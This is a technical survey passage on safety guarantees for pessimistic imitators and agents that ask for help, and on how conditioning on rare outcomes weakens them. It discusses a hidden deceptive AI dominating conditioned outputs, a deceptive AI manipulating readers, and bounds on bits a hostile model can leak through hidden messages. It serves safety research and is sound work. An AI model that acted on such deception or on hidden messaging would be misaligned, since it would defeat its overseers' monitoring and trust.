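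Keeping the imitator in a safe place until it has finished learning does not solve this, because Theorem 1 shows that queries become rarer over time but does not guarantee that they ever stop. Demski pointed out that for a list of all programs up to a given length, the best available bound on the time to convergence grows faster than any computable function of that length.

Killing the demonstrator need not violate fairness. In Holtman's example, she does nothing after the fatal action, and she would also do nothing if she had taken it herself. Her inaction therefore counts as her policy in the theorems. Her protection comes instead from a true model that rules out the fatal action and stays in the top set.

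## Other guarantees that rest on asking for help or declining to answer

The pessimistic imitator is one of several algorithms whose safety proofs depend on handing a decision to a helper or declining to make it. These algorithms differ in how good the helper has to be and in what they guarantee. Some guarantee good results rather than resemblance to the helper, which changes what their safety proofs can cover.

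### An agent that respects precedent

The minimum rule comes from Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent, which seeks reward rather than imitating anyone. A mentor can choose actions on the agent's behalf, and the agent keeps one list of models of the world and another of models of the mentor. At each step it takes the most probable world-models until together they hold a fraction β of the posterior weight. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and the agent looks for the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

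To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and computes the reward the mentor would get. It asks if that reward exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if that pessimistic value is zero.

The main safety theorem is that, for any event E that has never happened before, the agent probably never takes the action that first causes E, provided β is close enough to 1. The proof uses an imaginary "doomsday" model for each event.

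1. The doomsday model matches the real world until E happens, and after that every reward is zero.
2. Until E happens, it predicts exactly as well as the true model, so its weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's.
3. With β high enough, the doomsday model is always among those the agent plans with, so any plan that brings E about at once has a pessimistic value of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan is worth zero.

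The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the doomsday model. Suppose the true world-model has a prior weight of 0.1 and the doomsday model takes 20 more bits to write down, which makes its weight about a million times smaller. To keep the bound below 1%, 1 − β must then be about one in a billion. Nobody has to name E in advance, but E must be simple enough to compute for its doomsday model to be on the list.

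The theorem covers only first occurrences. If the mentor once loses a client and rewards continue, this refutes the doomsday model for losing a client, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid losing another.

It also does not bound the probability of E, as an example in the same paper shows. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, whatever the value of β. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased. E would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually when the agent runs.

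This is consistent with the safety theorem because the theorem allows the mentor to take the last step. With β close to 1, the agent probably avoids the choice that would convince the observer, and one of the mentor's own tosses convinces the observer instead. Theorem 5 for the pessimistic imitator, though weak, limits the probability of the event itself.

In the limit, the agent's expected reward matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Neither result comes with a convergence rate.

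### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019) proves rates in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, but under much stronger assumptions. The world is one of N known possibilities with finitely many states and actions, and each possibility comes with a model of an advisor. Some actions lead into traps, which permanently reduce the reward the agent can get. The advisor never takes such an action, and in every state she takes a best long-run action with probability greater than some ε, which may be small.

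The agent periodically draws one hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it has not discarded. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action here, the agent delegates the choice to her. As long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, every action it takes alone is one the advisor might have taken, so it is not a trap.

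Kosoy bounds the *regret*, the shortfall in reward compared with the best possible policy. The advisor can therefore perform poorly. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts uniformly at random qualifies if ε is small enough, and the agent still learns to act well.

If H is the number of steps over which future rewards matter, the bound on average regret per step shrinks as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). Multiplying H by 16 therefore halves the regret bound and roughly doubles the number of delegations. Both also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, N^1.5 is 1,000, so, ignoring an unspecified constant, the regret bound rules nothing out until H exceeds about 10¹² steps.

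Kosoy's agent checks whether the advisor might take an action, but not how often. In the earlier example, the models give action b probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator plays b by itself with probability 0.1, while Kosoy's agent could play b every time if b earns more reward.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen asked whether there is no limit on the agent's probability of falling into a trap if the demonstrator falls into it with probability one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed this, because her paper assumes that the advisor's probability of falling into a trap is exactly zero. She thought the result would be straightforward to extend to an advisor whose probability of an unsafe action is far below ε.

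Cohen cared most about the ratio between the agent's and the advisor's probabilities of an unsafe action, and did not want programmers to have to know the advisor's probability in advance. Kosoy responded by pointing to a related setting of hers with a softer assumption. In that setting, the bound on the advisor's risk in each round falls exponentially as a parameter rises, but the bound on the agent's risk over a whole run falls only in inverse proportion to the parameter. In her words, "it's not a ratio but there is some relationship". Raising the parameter from 10 to 20 cuts the advisor's bound by a factor of about 22,000 and halves the agent's bound.

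The agent's bound depends on the logarithm of the advisor's, much as Theorem 5 depends on the logarithm of D(B). Neither result keeps the ratio under a fixed limit. Kosoy attributed the remaining differences to her goal of near-optimal performance, which the advisor does not achieve and which requires stronger assumptions than imitation does. Her parameters also describe how reliable the advisor is, whereas Cohen noted that setting α requires only a guess at the true model's prior weight.

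### A noisy expert

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows the expert's answers to be noisy. The learner fits a model of the expert's choices and asks only when the data do not show clearly which action the expert prefers. Its regret bound comes from the error of the underlying regression method. The number of queries also depends on how varied the possible models are, and on how often the best policy visits situations where the expert only slightly prefers one action to another. The learner works in episodes that restart, so the results do not cover a client who leaves for good.

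### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The pessimistic imitator and Kosoy's agent both need a list of hypotheses and a posterior over them, which is usually impossible to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between inputs instead. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

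An assumption called *local generalization* lets the agent apply what it learns from one case to another. If the mentor's action was right for one input, the loss from using it for a similar input is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, two otherwise similar spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, an agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps has a worst-case chance of catastrophe that approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction uses many tiny risks. Suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is right. The wrong one carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at its edges,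 for an average of 1 in 80,000.

An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about no more than 1,000 sections. Over a million steps it makes about 475,000 wrong guesses in the other sections, and its chance of survival is about 0.3%. The pessimistic imitator would do better here by asking more. With all 2^20,000 possible policies on its list and α small enough to keep them all, it would ask once in each section it visited, about 20,000 queries in total, and never make a mistake.

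Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by restricting the mentor to a class of policies simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. Their algorithm normally follows a standard online learner, but it asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The online learner keeps the number of mistakes low and the distance check limits the harm from each one, so the agent's extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned number of steps T grows.

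The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, shows that it can. The same kind of algorithm works because the agent never observes the risks, so a single run satisfies the bound for every risk function that fits local generalization. One can choose these functions to measure how the agent's actions change which states it reaches. A small total risk then implies that the agent ends up in states about as good as the mentor's. The bound on lost reward is roughly T times the bound on the extra risk.

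Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. However, if it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the number of queries and the total lost reward after T steps grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the share of steps that need a query falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps when n is 1. When n is 10, the share is still about 53% after a million steps and takes 10⁴⁴ steps to reach 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could improve them considerably.

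The risk bound also allows a slip, since it limits only the difference between the agent's and the mentor's chances of catastrophe. Unless T is enormous, it gives nearly the same guarantee for a mentor who fails one time in a billion as for one who fails one time in a million.

### Consensus without a helper

Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling declines to answer instead of asking a helper. With a single round and the strictest setting, it matches the minimum rule, as explained earlier. If it rejects a response, it can draw again, for up to R rounds. The table shows results for two pairs of models, with each model named after the probability it gives to action a.

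| Models | Rounds | Probability of a | Probability of b | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 1 (the minimum rule) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 90% and 60% | 2 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 90% and 60% | No limit | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 60% and 0% | 1 (the minimum rule) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 0% | 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 60% and 0% | No limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With two rounds, consensus sampling gives each action its minimum probability across the models, multiplied by one plus the chance of rejection in a single round. For the 90% and 60% models this factor is 1.3, which is also the most by which the pessimistic imitator can multiply an action's true probability. The imitator keeps to this limit by asking the demonstrator for help, while consensus sampling gets its factor by drawing again after a rejection.

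More rounds reduce refusals but make the method less responsive to disagreement between the models. The 60% and 0% models disagree strongly, and with one round the method usually refuses. Without a limit on rounds, it always plays b, a probability 2.5 times what the 60% model assigns to b. The pessimistic imitator would instead query 60% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times its average chance under the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" and doesn't require knowing which models are safest. For a single response, this is a bounded-factor guarantee with no slip, which the pessimistic imitator does not have. It also limits a hostile model to leaking at most log₂(R + 1) bits through a message hidden in the response, or two bits when R is 3.

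However, the factor applies to each response separately. If a harm depends on the combination of 100 responses and R is 2, the factors can multiply to 2¹⁰⁰, the same crude limit that applies to the pessimistic imitator over 100 steps.

Refusals can also be frequent. Suppose two of three models are safe and the probabilities they share add up to 0.2. The chance of no answer after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 44 rounds, and the safety guarantee then allows 44 times the safe models' risk.

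### What the guarantees have in common

Most of these methods treat disagreement between plausible models as a sign of danger. If the true model is among them, the models cannot all allow a harmful action that the true one rules out. This works without identifying the true model or specifying the harm. Plaut and colleagues instead use distance from past queries as the sign of danger, since policies that agree on every past query can still differ on an input far from all of them.

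The table compares what each method requires and provides.

| Method | Helper or safe models | Guarantee | Queries or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, pessimistic imitator | Any demonstrator on the list | Events unlikely under her stay unlikely, apart from a slip | At most of order t^(2/3) in t steps |
| Cohen and Hutter, pessimistic agent | Any mentor on the list | Probably never causes an event for the first time; reward at least the mentor's in the limit | Probability goes to zero, with no rate |
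| Kosoy, delegative learning | Never enters traps; sometimes acts optimally | Reward close to the best possible | Of order H^(1/4) |
| Sekhari and colleagues, selective queries | Noisy expert | Low regret over episodes that restart | Depends on the models and on close choices |
| Plaut and colleagues, distance check | Fixed, deterministic mentor from a learnable class | Reward close to the mentor's | Of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
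| Kalai and colleagues, consensus sampling | At least s safe models, no helper | Risk of each response at most R times the safe models' average | Fewer as R and the overlap between models grow |

Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap. The mentors in the other methods may make mistakes, but the guarantees then allow the agent to make similar ones. Mistakes may be irreversible for every method in the table except the selective queries, which need restarts, and consensus sampling, which does not model the world.

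Only the pessimistic imitator is guaranteed to act like its demonstrator over a whole history. An agent that gets more reward than its helper must sometimes act differently from her, as in the coin example, and a good statistical test will eventually detect this. Whether the difference is harmful depends on what the reward leaves out. Kosoy's proof assumes that the reward captures everything that matters, so an action that preserves long-run reward is safe by definition. Imitation doesn't require this assumption, but it also gives the agent no incentive to choose heads.

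### When the helper is slow, absent or out of her depth

Every method that uses a helper has the problem of slow responses described earlier for the pessimistic imitator. Consensus sampling avoids waiting but counts a refusal as safe. This is reasonable for an image generator but not for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, but as the agent learns to act without help, the mentor may lose the skill that the guarantee depends on. A backup driver who takes the wheel of an autonomous car once a month may drive worse than she did when the car was learning from her every day.

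Sometimes no helper is available. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as a person does after food poisoning, but their model does not include this kind of learning. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

A guarantee that an agent will match its mentor's safety offers little protection over long runs if the mentor is only fairly safe. If she has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. An agent that matches her will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 10,000 steps too.

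Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never have stumbled into it herself. If she chooses the action instead, she doesn't need to recognise the danger, but she still has to know what to do. With these methods, the agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar to it, and the situation may be just as unfamiliar to her.

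Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to avoid traps in every state, including states she would hardly ever reach by herself. An agent that outperforms her by following a better plan may regularly take her to such states and then ask her what to do.

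## What conditioning on an outcome does to the bound

If the travel agency's owner wants better results than the demonstrator usually gets, they can try *conditioning on an outcome*, which means making the imitator act as it predicts the demonstrator would in the cases where a chosen result O follows. Conditioning weakens the guarantees on imitation, especially when O is rare. The calculations below use only Bayes' rule and the guarantees defined earlier, and are original except where credited to a named work.

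### Conditioning histories and conditioning actions

To condition whole histories, one discards every history in which O does not happen and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to one:

D(h | O) = D(h) / D(O) if O happens in h, and 0 otherwise.

The probability of an event B then becomes

D(B | O) = D(B and O) / D(O).

An imitator cannot pick a whole history, because the environment supplies the observations. It can only apply Bayes' rule to each action as it comes:

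P(a | history, O) = P(a | history) × P(O | history, a) / P(O | history).

Conditioning on O doubles the probability of an action that makes O twice as likely as usual. Russo (2026) studies the resulting policy in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Several common ways of training language models approximate this policy by collecting attempts, keeping the successful ones and training on the actions in them.

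The two versions agree if the environment is deterministic, as it is when a model writes text and each new word is added to the words before it. In other environments they can differ, because successful histories contain what Russo calls "lucky draws" as well as well-chosen actions, and an imitator can copy only the actions.

For example, let O be that a client signs a yearly contract. The demonstrator offers a large discount to 1% of clients, and nobody signs without one. Half of the clients who get the offer sign. The other half hesitate, and she offers 1% of those a second discount, which always works. About 0.5% of her clients sign, and one in 20,000 gets two discounts. About 1% of her successful histories contain two discounts. But an imitator that conditions each action on O offers a discount at every opportunity, so half of its clients get two. That is 10,000 times her rate, even though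 the probability of O is about one in 200.

The rest of the argument conditions whole histories on the outcome, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The argument applies directly to a model that writes text, but in a random environment, an imitator that conditions each action instead can do worse.

### Perfect imitation

Suppose the imitator is a perfect copy, so that I and D are the same. The event "B and O" is at most as likely as B, so

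D(B | O) ≤ D(B) / D(O).

Conditioning can therefore make an event up to 1/D(O) times as likely, and it does so whenever B always leads to O.

Let O be a yearly profit so large that the agency would make it in only one year in a million with the demonstrator in charge. Half of these profits come from fraud, and fraud always produces them. Her probability of committing fraud in a given year is then 5 × 10⁻⁷. After conditioning, it is

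5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁶ = 1/2.

The imitator has made no mistake, yet a perfect copy of an almost perfectly honest person now commits fraud half the time.

If fraud usually failed, conditioning on success would multiply its probability by a smaller factor but could still raise it to the same level. Suppose she committed fraud in one year in 20,000 and only 1% of frauds produced the profit. Fraud would still account for half of the successes, so conditioning would raise its probability to one half, an increase by a factor of 10,000. The result depends on the share of successes that involve fraud, and we can infer little about that share from a person's good record.

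Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator of humans probably would not seize control therefore does not apply to an imitator conditioned on O. Such an imitator reproduces only the tiny fraction of human behaviour that ends in O, and an act that is very unusual for humans in general can be typical of that fraction.

### A bounded factor

Now suppose that imitation is imperfect but has a bounded-factor guarantee, so that I(B) ≤ c × D(B) for every event B. Applying the guarantee to "B and O" gives

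I(B | O) = I(B and O) / I(O) ≤ c × D(B and O) / I(O) = c × D(B | O) × D(O) / I(O).

If the imitator reached O as often as the demonstrator does, the last ratio would be 1 and the factor c would survive conditioning. But the guarantee only limits how likely events can be, so it does not stop I(O) from being far smaller than D(O). One can try to get a lower limit by applying it to the event that O does not happen:

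I(O) ≥ 1 − c × (1 − D(O)).

With c equal to 2, the right-hand side is positive only if the demonstrator reaches O more than half the time. For rare outcomes, the ratio D(O)/I(O) can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of the demonstrator's large profits come from skill and one comes from fraud. Conditioned on a large profit, she would commit fraud 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that an imitator copies her except that it hasn't learned the skill and does something ordinary instead. It satisfies the guarantee with c barely above 1. But all its large profits come from fraud, so conditioned on a large profit, it commits fraud every time.

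Failing to learn a rare skill does no harm in plain imitation, but it can be dangerous under conditioning because it removes the good ways of reaching O and leaves the bad ones. The pessimistic imitator may be especially prone to this, since by design it underestimates the probability of every action. Cohen and colleagues note that their KL bound allows "some events that only the demonstrator would cause", and a skilful success could be one of them.

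A guarantee in both directions would solve the problem. If every event were also at least 1/k times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, then D(O)/I(O) could not exceed k. After conditioning on O, any event would be at most c × k times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. The Bayesian mixture has such a lower limit, with k equal to 1/w(true), but it has no finite upper limit c.

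### A slip

Most achievable guarantees also allow a small chance that the imitator departs from its demonstrator. Suppose the imitator is a perfect copy except that, with probability one in a million, it follows a different model for the whole run, and that this model reaches O one time in ten. In ordinary use, this exception adds at most one in a million to the probability of any event, so testers would need about a million runs to see it once.

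Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that a Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to assign some credence to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out.

The stray model contributes 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁷, to the probability of O. Its share of the conditioned imitator's behaviour is therefore about

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + D(O)).

| How often the demonstrator reaches O | Share of conditioned behaviour that follows the stray model |
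|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99% |
| Never | 100% |

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on O multiplies the odds that the stray model is acting by 0.1/D(O), which is 100 in the first row and 100 million in the fourth. The odds rise whenever the stray model reaches O more often than the demonstrator does, even if the stray model isn't hostile.

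For the pessimistic imitator, the slip is α/w(true), which limits the chance that it ever drops the true model. In the worst case, every run in which it drops the true model reaches O. If all other runs match the demonstrator, the bad runs could make up as much as

(α/w) / (α/w + D(O))

of the conditioned behaviour. With w at 0.1 and α at 0.01, the slip is 10%, so it could outweigh any outcome that the demonstrator reaches less than 10% of the time. The travel agency experiment had a much smaller slip, about 5 × 10⁻⁹. That is at most 0.5% of the behaviour conditioned on a one-in-a-million outcome, but up to 84% for a one-in-a-billion outcome.

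To keep the slip's share below 1% for a one-in-a-billion outcome, α/w has to be about 10⁻¹¹. If w is 0.1, α must drop from 0.01 to 10⁻¹², which makes the constant Q in the theorems 10³⁰ times as large.

### Outcomes the demonstrator never reaches

If D(O) is zero, a strict bounded-factor guarantee requires

I(O) ≤ c × 0 = 0.

An imitator with this guarantee never reaches O, so conditioning it on O requires dividing zero by zero. The guarantee is therefore incompatible with the aim, whatever the value of c. If the guarantee allows a slip, O can happen, but then everything the conditioned imitator does comes from that slip, however small. A commenter on the paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues objected more generally that staying close to a trusted person works only until one wants an AI to do something the person could not.

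Probabilities of exactly zero may be uncommon in practice, since a person who sometimes types at random could produce any text. Suppose O is a proof of 1,000 characters and each correct character has at least a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. Then D(O) is at least 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so conditioning on O is well defined. But a bound loosened by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ excludes nothing of practical interest, and any realistic slip would be far larger than D(O).

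### Why queries do not help

Queries protect a plain imitator because the demonstrator's answer is, by definition, the right one to imitate. A conditioned imitator needs to know what the demonstrator would do in a run that is going to succeed, but when it queries her, she acts as she ordinarily would.

Suppose O requires 20 particular choices in a row, each of which the demonstrator makes half the time, so that D(O) is about one in a million. A perfectly conditioned imitator makes all 20. If it lets her make five of them, she makes all five the way O requires only one time in 32. Her choices keep the run close to her normal behaviour, which is safe but defeats the purpose of conditioning.

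One could instead condition every model in the top set on O and then apply the minimum rule. But models that give almost the same predictions for the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour can differ completely on her rare successes. For example, two models might each give O a probability of one in a million and differ only in that she achieves it by skill in one and by fraud in the other. After conditioning, each model gives probability zero to the other's method, so the minimums are zero and the imitator always queries her. Her answers are nearly always ordinary, and both models predict those equally well, so their weights do not change. On average it takes about a million queries before an answer shows which model is right. The theorem that queries become rare does not help here, because it concerns disagreement about what she will do next, which her answers resolve.

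The imitator could learn directly from her successes, but she needs about 1/D(O) attempts to produce each one. For the yearly profit, each success would take about a million years. A single success would also not show what share of successes come from fraud. In an environment that never restarts, she may not get a second attempt.

Conditioning each action on O also requires the probability that O will follow, which plain imitation does not use. Cohen and colleagues need no assumptions about how the environment works because an imitator does not have to learn its dynamics. Once the imitator is conditioned on O, it has to learn those dynamics at least well enough to predict O, and no theorem about imitation covers errors in that prediction.

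One such error can make the imitator often do what the demonstrator almost never does. Suppose O follows any action with probability one in a million, but the imitator wrongly believes that one odd action always leads to it. The demonstrator takes the odd action one time in a million. When the imitator is conditioned on O, Bayes' rule gives the odd action a weight of 10⁻⁶ × 1 and all the other actions together a weight of about 1 × 10⁻⁶. The imitator therefore takes the odd action about half the time, and O is no more likely than before.

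### The cost in KL divergence

Every history that survives conditioning becomes exactly 1/D(O) times as likely. The KL divergence in the safer direction is therefore

KL(D(·|O) ‖ D) = Σ D(h | O) × ln(1/D(O)) = ln(1/D(O)).

The KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the unconditioned one is ln(1/P(O)), which is about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion outcome. In the other direction, the divergence is infinite because conditioning gives probability zero to histories without O.

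Measured by KL divergence, conditioning on O changes the demonstrator's behaviour as little as possible while guaranteeing O. For any distribution that makes O certain, grouping histories only by whether O occurs already gives a divergence of ln(1/D(O)), and grouping can never increase divergence. This minimum change can still be large. A KL limit of 14 may look strict for a long history, but it allows conditioning on the one-in-a-million profit, and therefore fraud half the time.

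When the imitator is imperfect, the cost has a second part:

KL(I(·|O) ‖ D) = ln(1/I(O)) + average of ln(I(h)/D(h)) over the imitator's runs that reach O.

A bounded factor keeps the second part at or below ln c, but a slip does not limit it. Suppose the stray model's histories are e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. In ordinary use they add about 0.0001 to the divergence, because the imitator produces them one time in a million. After conditioning on a one-in-a-billion outcome, they make up 99% of the imitator's behaviour and add about 99 to the divergence.

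### When conditioning is mild

These calculations show that disasters can remain very unlikely when the imitator is conditioned on an outcome that is not very rare. If the owner asks for the kind of month that the demonstrator has one time in a hundred, a perfect imitator makes any event at most 100 times as likely as it is for the demonstrator. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance would then have at most a one-in-ten-million chance.

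Mild conditioning also helps with the missing lower limit on I(O), because if O is common enough, one can let the imitator run without conditioning and count how often O happens. For a guarantee with a factor c and a slip s, the conditioned bound is

I(B | O) ≤ (c × D(B) + s) / I(O).

With c = 2, s = 10⁻⁶ and I(O) measured at 1%, the bound is 200 × D(B) + 10⁻⁴. The factor of 200 is tolerable, but if B is a disaster with D(B) = 10⁻⁹, nearly all of the bound comes from the slip s, which conditioning has multiplied by 100.

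Russo makes the strongest case for conditioning. He proves that exact conditioning of each action never lowers the chance of success, and that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- the relative improvement in the chance of success from conditioning the current action;
- the size of the change in the policy, which he measures by the chi-squared divergence (the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)², weighted by the old probabilities);
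- how much the chance of success varies between the actions the old policy might take, measured as the variance divided by the square of the mean.

In his example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success changes the choice probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. This closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option. So when exact conditioning fails, it is harmless because it hardly changes the policy. Developers can measure the change by comparing the original and conditioned policies on successful runs they already have.

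This theorem is compatible with the fraud example because it counts only O as success. If we treat each whole history as a single choice, conditioning on the large profit raises the success rate from one in a million to certainty, and the chi-squared divergence is 1/D(O) − 1, or 999,999. The larger the divergence, the more room there is for side effects. Russo warns that conditioning on a proxy, such as a score above some threshold, can produce larger improvements that don't match the true objective.

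Even the guarantee of improvement depends on the baseline. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that imitating actions according to the outcomes they led to does not necessarily improve a policy. Suppose one travel agent tries to delight her clients and succeeds 90% of the time, while her colleague tries to cut costs and happens to delight 30% of his. If we pool equal numbers of their records and condition on delighted clients, the imitator uses her approach 75% of the time and delights 75% of clients. That is better than the pooled average of 60%, as Russo's theorem guarantees, but worse than the 90% it would achieve by copying only her.

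### What causes rare successes

A rare success may also be entirely benign. People have exceptional years through skill, effort or luck, and if nearly all of the demonstrator's large profits came from these, a perfectly conditioned imitator would nearly always be honest. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) contrasts conditioning with optimisation. A conditioned model returns situations that meet the condition, weighted by how likely they were to begin with, whereas an optimiser told to maximise profit would look for the most profitable plan, however strange. Conditioning therefore favours the most common ways of reaching O, and its safety depends on what those are.

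*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictors of the world. Given an observation, such a model infers what probably caused it and predicts what would come next. The paper's example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A language model's demonstrator is everyone and everything that produces its training text, so asking for better work can change who or what the model imitates.

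They think the danger begins when people ask for more than humans would be likely to produce. Suppose someone asks for a complete solution, written within a year, to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, which humans are very unlikely to find so quickly. A good predictor might treat a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers as the most likely source of a text claiming to contain one, and then write what such an AI would write. This could happen even if the training data contained no examples of such an AI, as long as the predictor assigned some probability to its existence and could make a reasonable guess at its methods.

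They report that a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI had written it. This is only weak evidence, because further training may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI, and it gave a different answer when the question about authorship came at the beginning.

Also, a predictor can be conditioned only on observations, not on the facts behind them. The agency's owner can ask for a year in which the accounts show a large profit, but false accounts would satisfy this condition just as true ones would. More observations can rule out some bad explanations but not others. *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a hypothetical AI researcher called Alice who does very well on a set of test problems. She could be an honest expert, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a deceptive AI. Adding the condition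 that she has proved 132 theorems makes luck unlikely, but a capable deceptive AI could prove them too.

### The limit on safe requests, and its critics

Hubinger and colleagues argue that no condition is safe if its probability is below a certain floor. Suppose the predictor assigns some probability to a hidden, hostile AI that already exists and can produce any observation people might ask for. This AI is like the stray model, except that it always reaches O. If the probability of O without the hidden AI is lower than the probability that the hidden AI exists, most of the conditioned behaviour comes from the hidden AI. The floor is lower if the hidden AI can meet the condition only some of the time.

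*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) contains the closest published parallel to the stray-model calculation. If a condition has probability x without a hidden AI and is certain to hold with one, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. The post concludes that one should never use a condition less probable than the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding in some other way. If these odds are 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 4, the limit is 1 in 4,000. At that limit, conditioning makes a hidden AI 80% likely. Even if every run without a hidden AI succeeded, the chance of success would be 20%, the same as for the alternative.

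A commenter objected that the calculation depends heavily on the AI knowing which condition people will choose. If they picked one of ten at random, the AI could guess correctly only a tenth of the time, and the odds would rise by a factor of only 0.1/x. Someone replied, arguing that choosing at random doesn't help. With four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a natural probability of 1/8, a hidden AI guesses the right one with probability 1/4, so the odds double. They would also double if people asked for any one of the four, which has a natural probability of 1/2. In this example, choosing at random has the same effect as asking for something less demanding. The participants did not prove that this always holds.

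Commenters on *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about something more basic. One feared that very unlikely situations would mostly result from a past unlike our own, such as one in which a deceptive AI had already taken over. Another asked why this should be more likely than people having done something unusual, given how much a model learns about the world from its training data. A third doubted that the model would reconstruct any such history, since AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

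These objections concern the inputs to the arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself. The inputs are the probability of a bad cause, how reliably it produces O, and how likely O is without it, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real model. People who write a prompt may not know what condition they have imposed, and if they try many prompts and keep whichever gives the best results, they no longer know how unlikely their request was.

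Hubinger and colleagues suggest several ways to keep requests above the floor. One is to divide a problem into parts and run many separate predictions, each with a fairly likely condition. The results should not become the starting point for further predictions, because a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If the stray model's share is 0.01% per run, as in the first row of the table above, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs follows it is about 10%.

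Another suggestion is to condition on less demanding outcomes. Developers would test conditions in order from the most to the least likely, and stop when the results no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more demanding condition makes it more likely that the outcome has a bad cause, without producing better work.

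## Methods that select for outcomes, and the factor each one costs

Conditioning an imitator on an outcome can raise the probability of bad events by a factor that depends on how rare that outcome is. Some other methods fix this factor in advance, which limits how much they can improve the outcome.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the imitator makes n independent attempts, a score ranks them, and the system uses only the one with the highest score. The chosen attempt can contain an event B only if at least one of the n attempts does. If each attempt contains B with probability I(B), then

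P(B in the chosen attempt) ≤ 1 − (1 − I(B))ⁿ ≤ n × I(B).

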